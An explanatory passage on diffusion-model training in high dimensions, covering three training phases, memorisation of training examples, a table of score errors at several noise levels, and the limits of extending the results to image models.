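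In many dimensions, a noised training example almost always has only one plausible source, so the lowest possible training loss is almost zero. The model approaches it in three phases:

1. After a training time proportional to d, the model has learned a linear denoiser based on the covariance of the training data. This is when its score is most accurate.
2. Over longer times, up to some power of d, the training loss falls to nearly zero. The model fits a narrow bump around each training example. Away from the bumps it loses the covariance it had learned and treats its whole input as noise, so its estimate of x is zero, the average of the data.
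3. Only after a time longer than any power of d does the model reach the empirical score, which copies training examples.

The table gives the squared error per coordinate in predicting ε on new data, for standard Gaussian data in many dimensions.

| σ | Lowest possible | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4 | 8 |

At high noise, the overfitted model's error is close to the minimum. At σ = 0.5, its error is five times the minimum and four times the error of predicting no noise. The error doubles in phase 3 because the model returns an unrelated training example, which is further from x than the average is.

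Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also cite a more general 2026 result by Farghly and colleagues, which shows that the training loss and the population loss can't both be small unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. Without that many examples, a training loss near zero is therefore evidence against an accurate score.

A bump affects the output only when y is strongly aligned with its training example. The sampler starts from random noise, and in many dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the trajectory remains nearly perpendicular to every training example, so practically only the linear part of the score affects the samples. The proof covers training times up to slightly more than d, which includes the start of phase 2, when the training loss is already approaching zero.

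A model can avoid copying its training data and still generate the wrong distribution. With a linear score and Gaussian noise, it can produce only a Gaussian distribution, so its samples are new but reproduce at most the mean and covariance of the data, even if the data have several clusters. If the model completed phase 2 at every noise level, the samples would lose even the covariance and shrink to the average of the data.

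These results don't carry over directly to image models. The analysis doesn't cover convolution, attention, networks that learn new features, or data near a low-dimensional surface. Trained image networks also generate samples from distributions more complex than a Gaussian.

Even in this simple setting, the most accurate score doesn't always give the best samples. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues simulated the linear model on Gaussian data with 720 dimensions and 800 training examples, and compared several rules for how long to train at each noise level. When the sampler stopped early, a rule with a larger score error produced a distribution slightly closer to the correct one than the rule that minimized the score error at every level. A possible reason is that errors at different noise levels can partly cancel during sampling, but not in a sum of squared errors.
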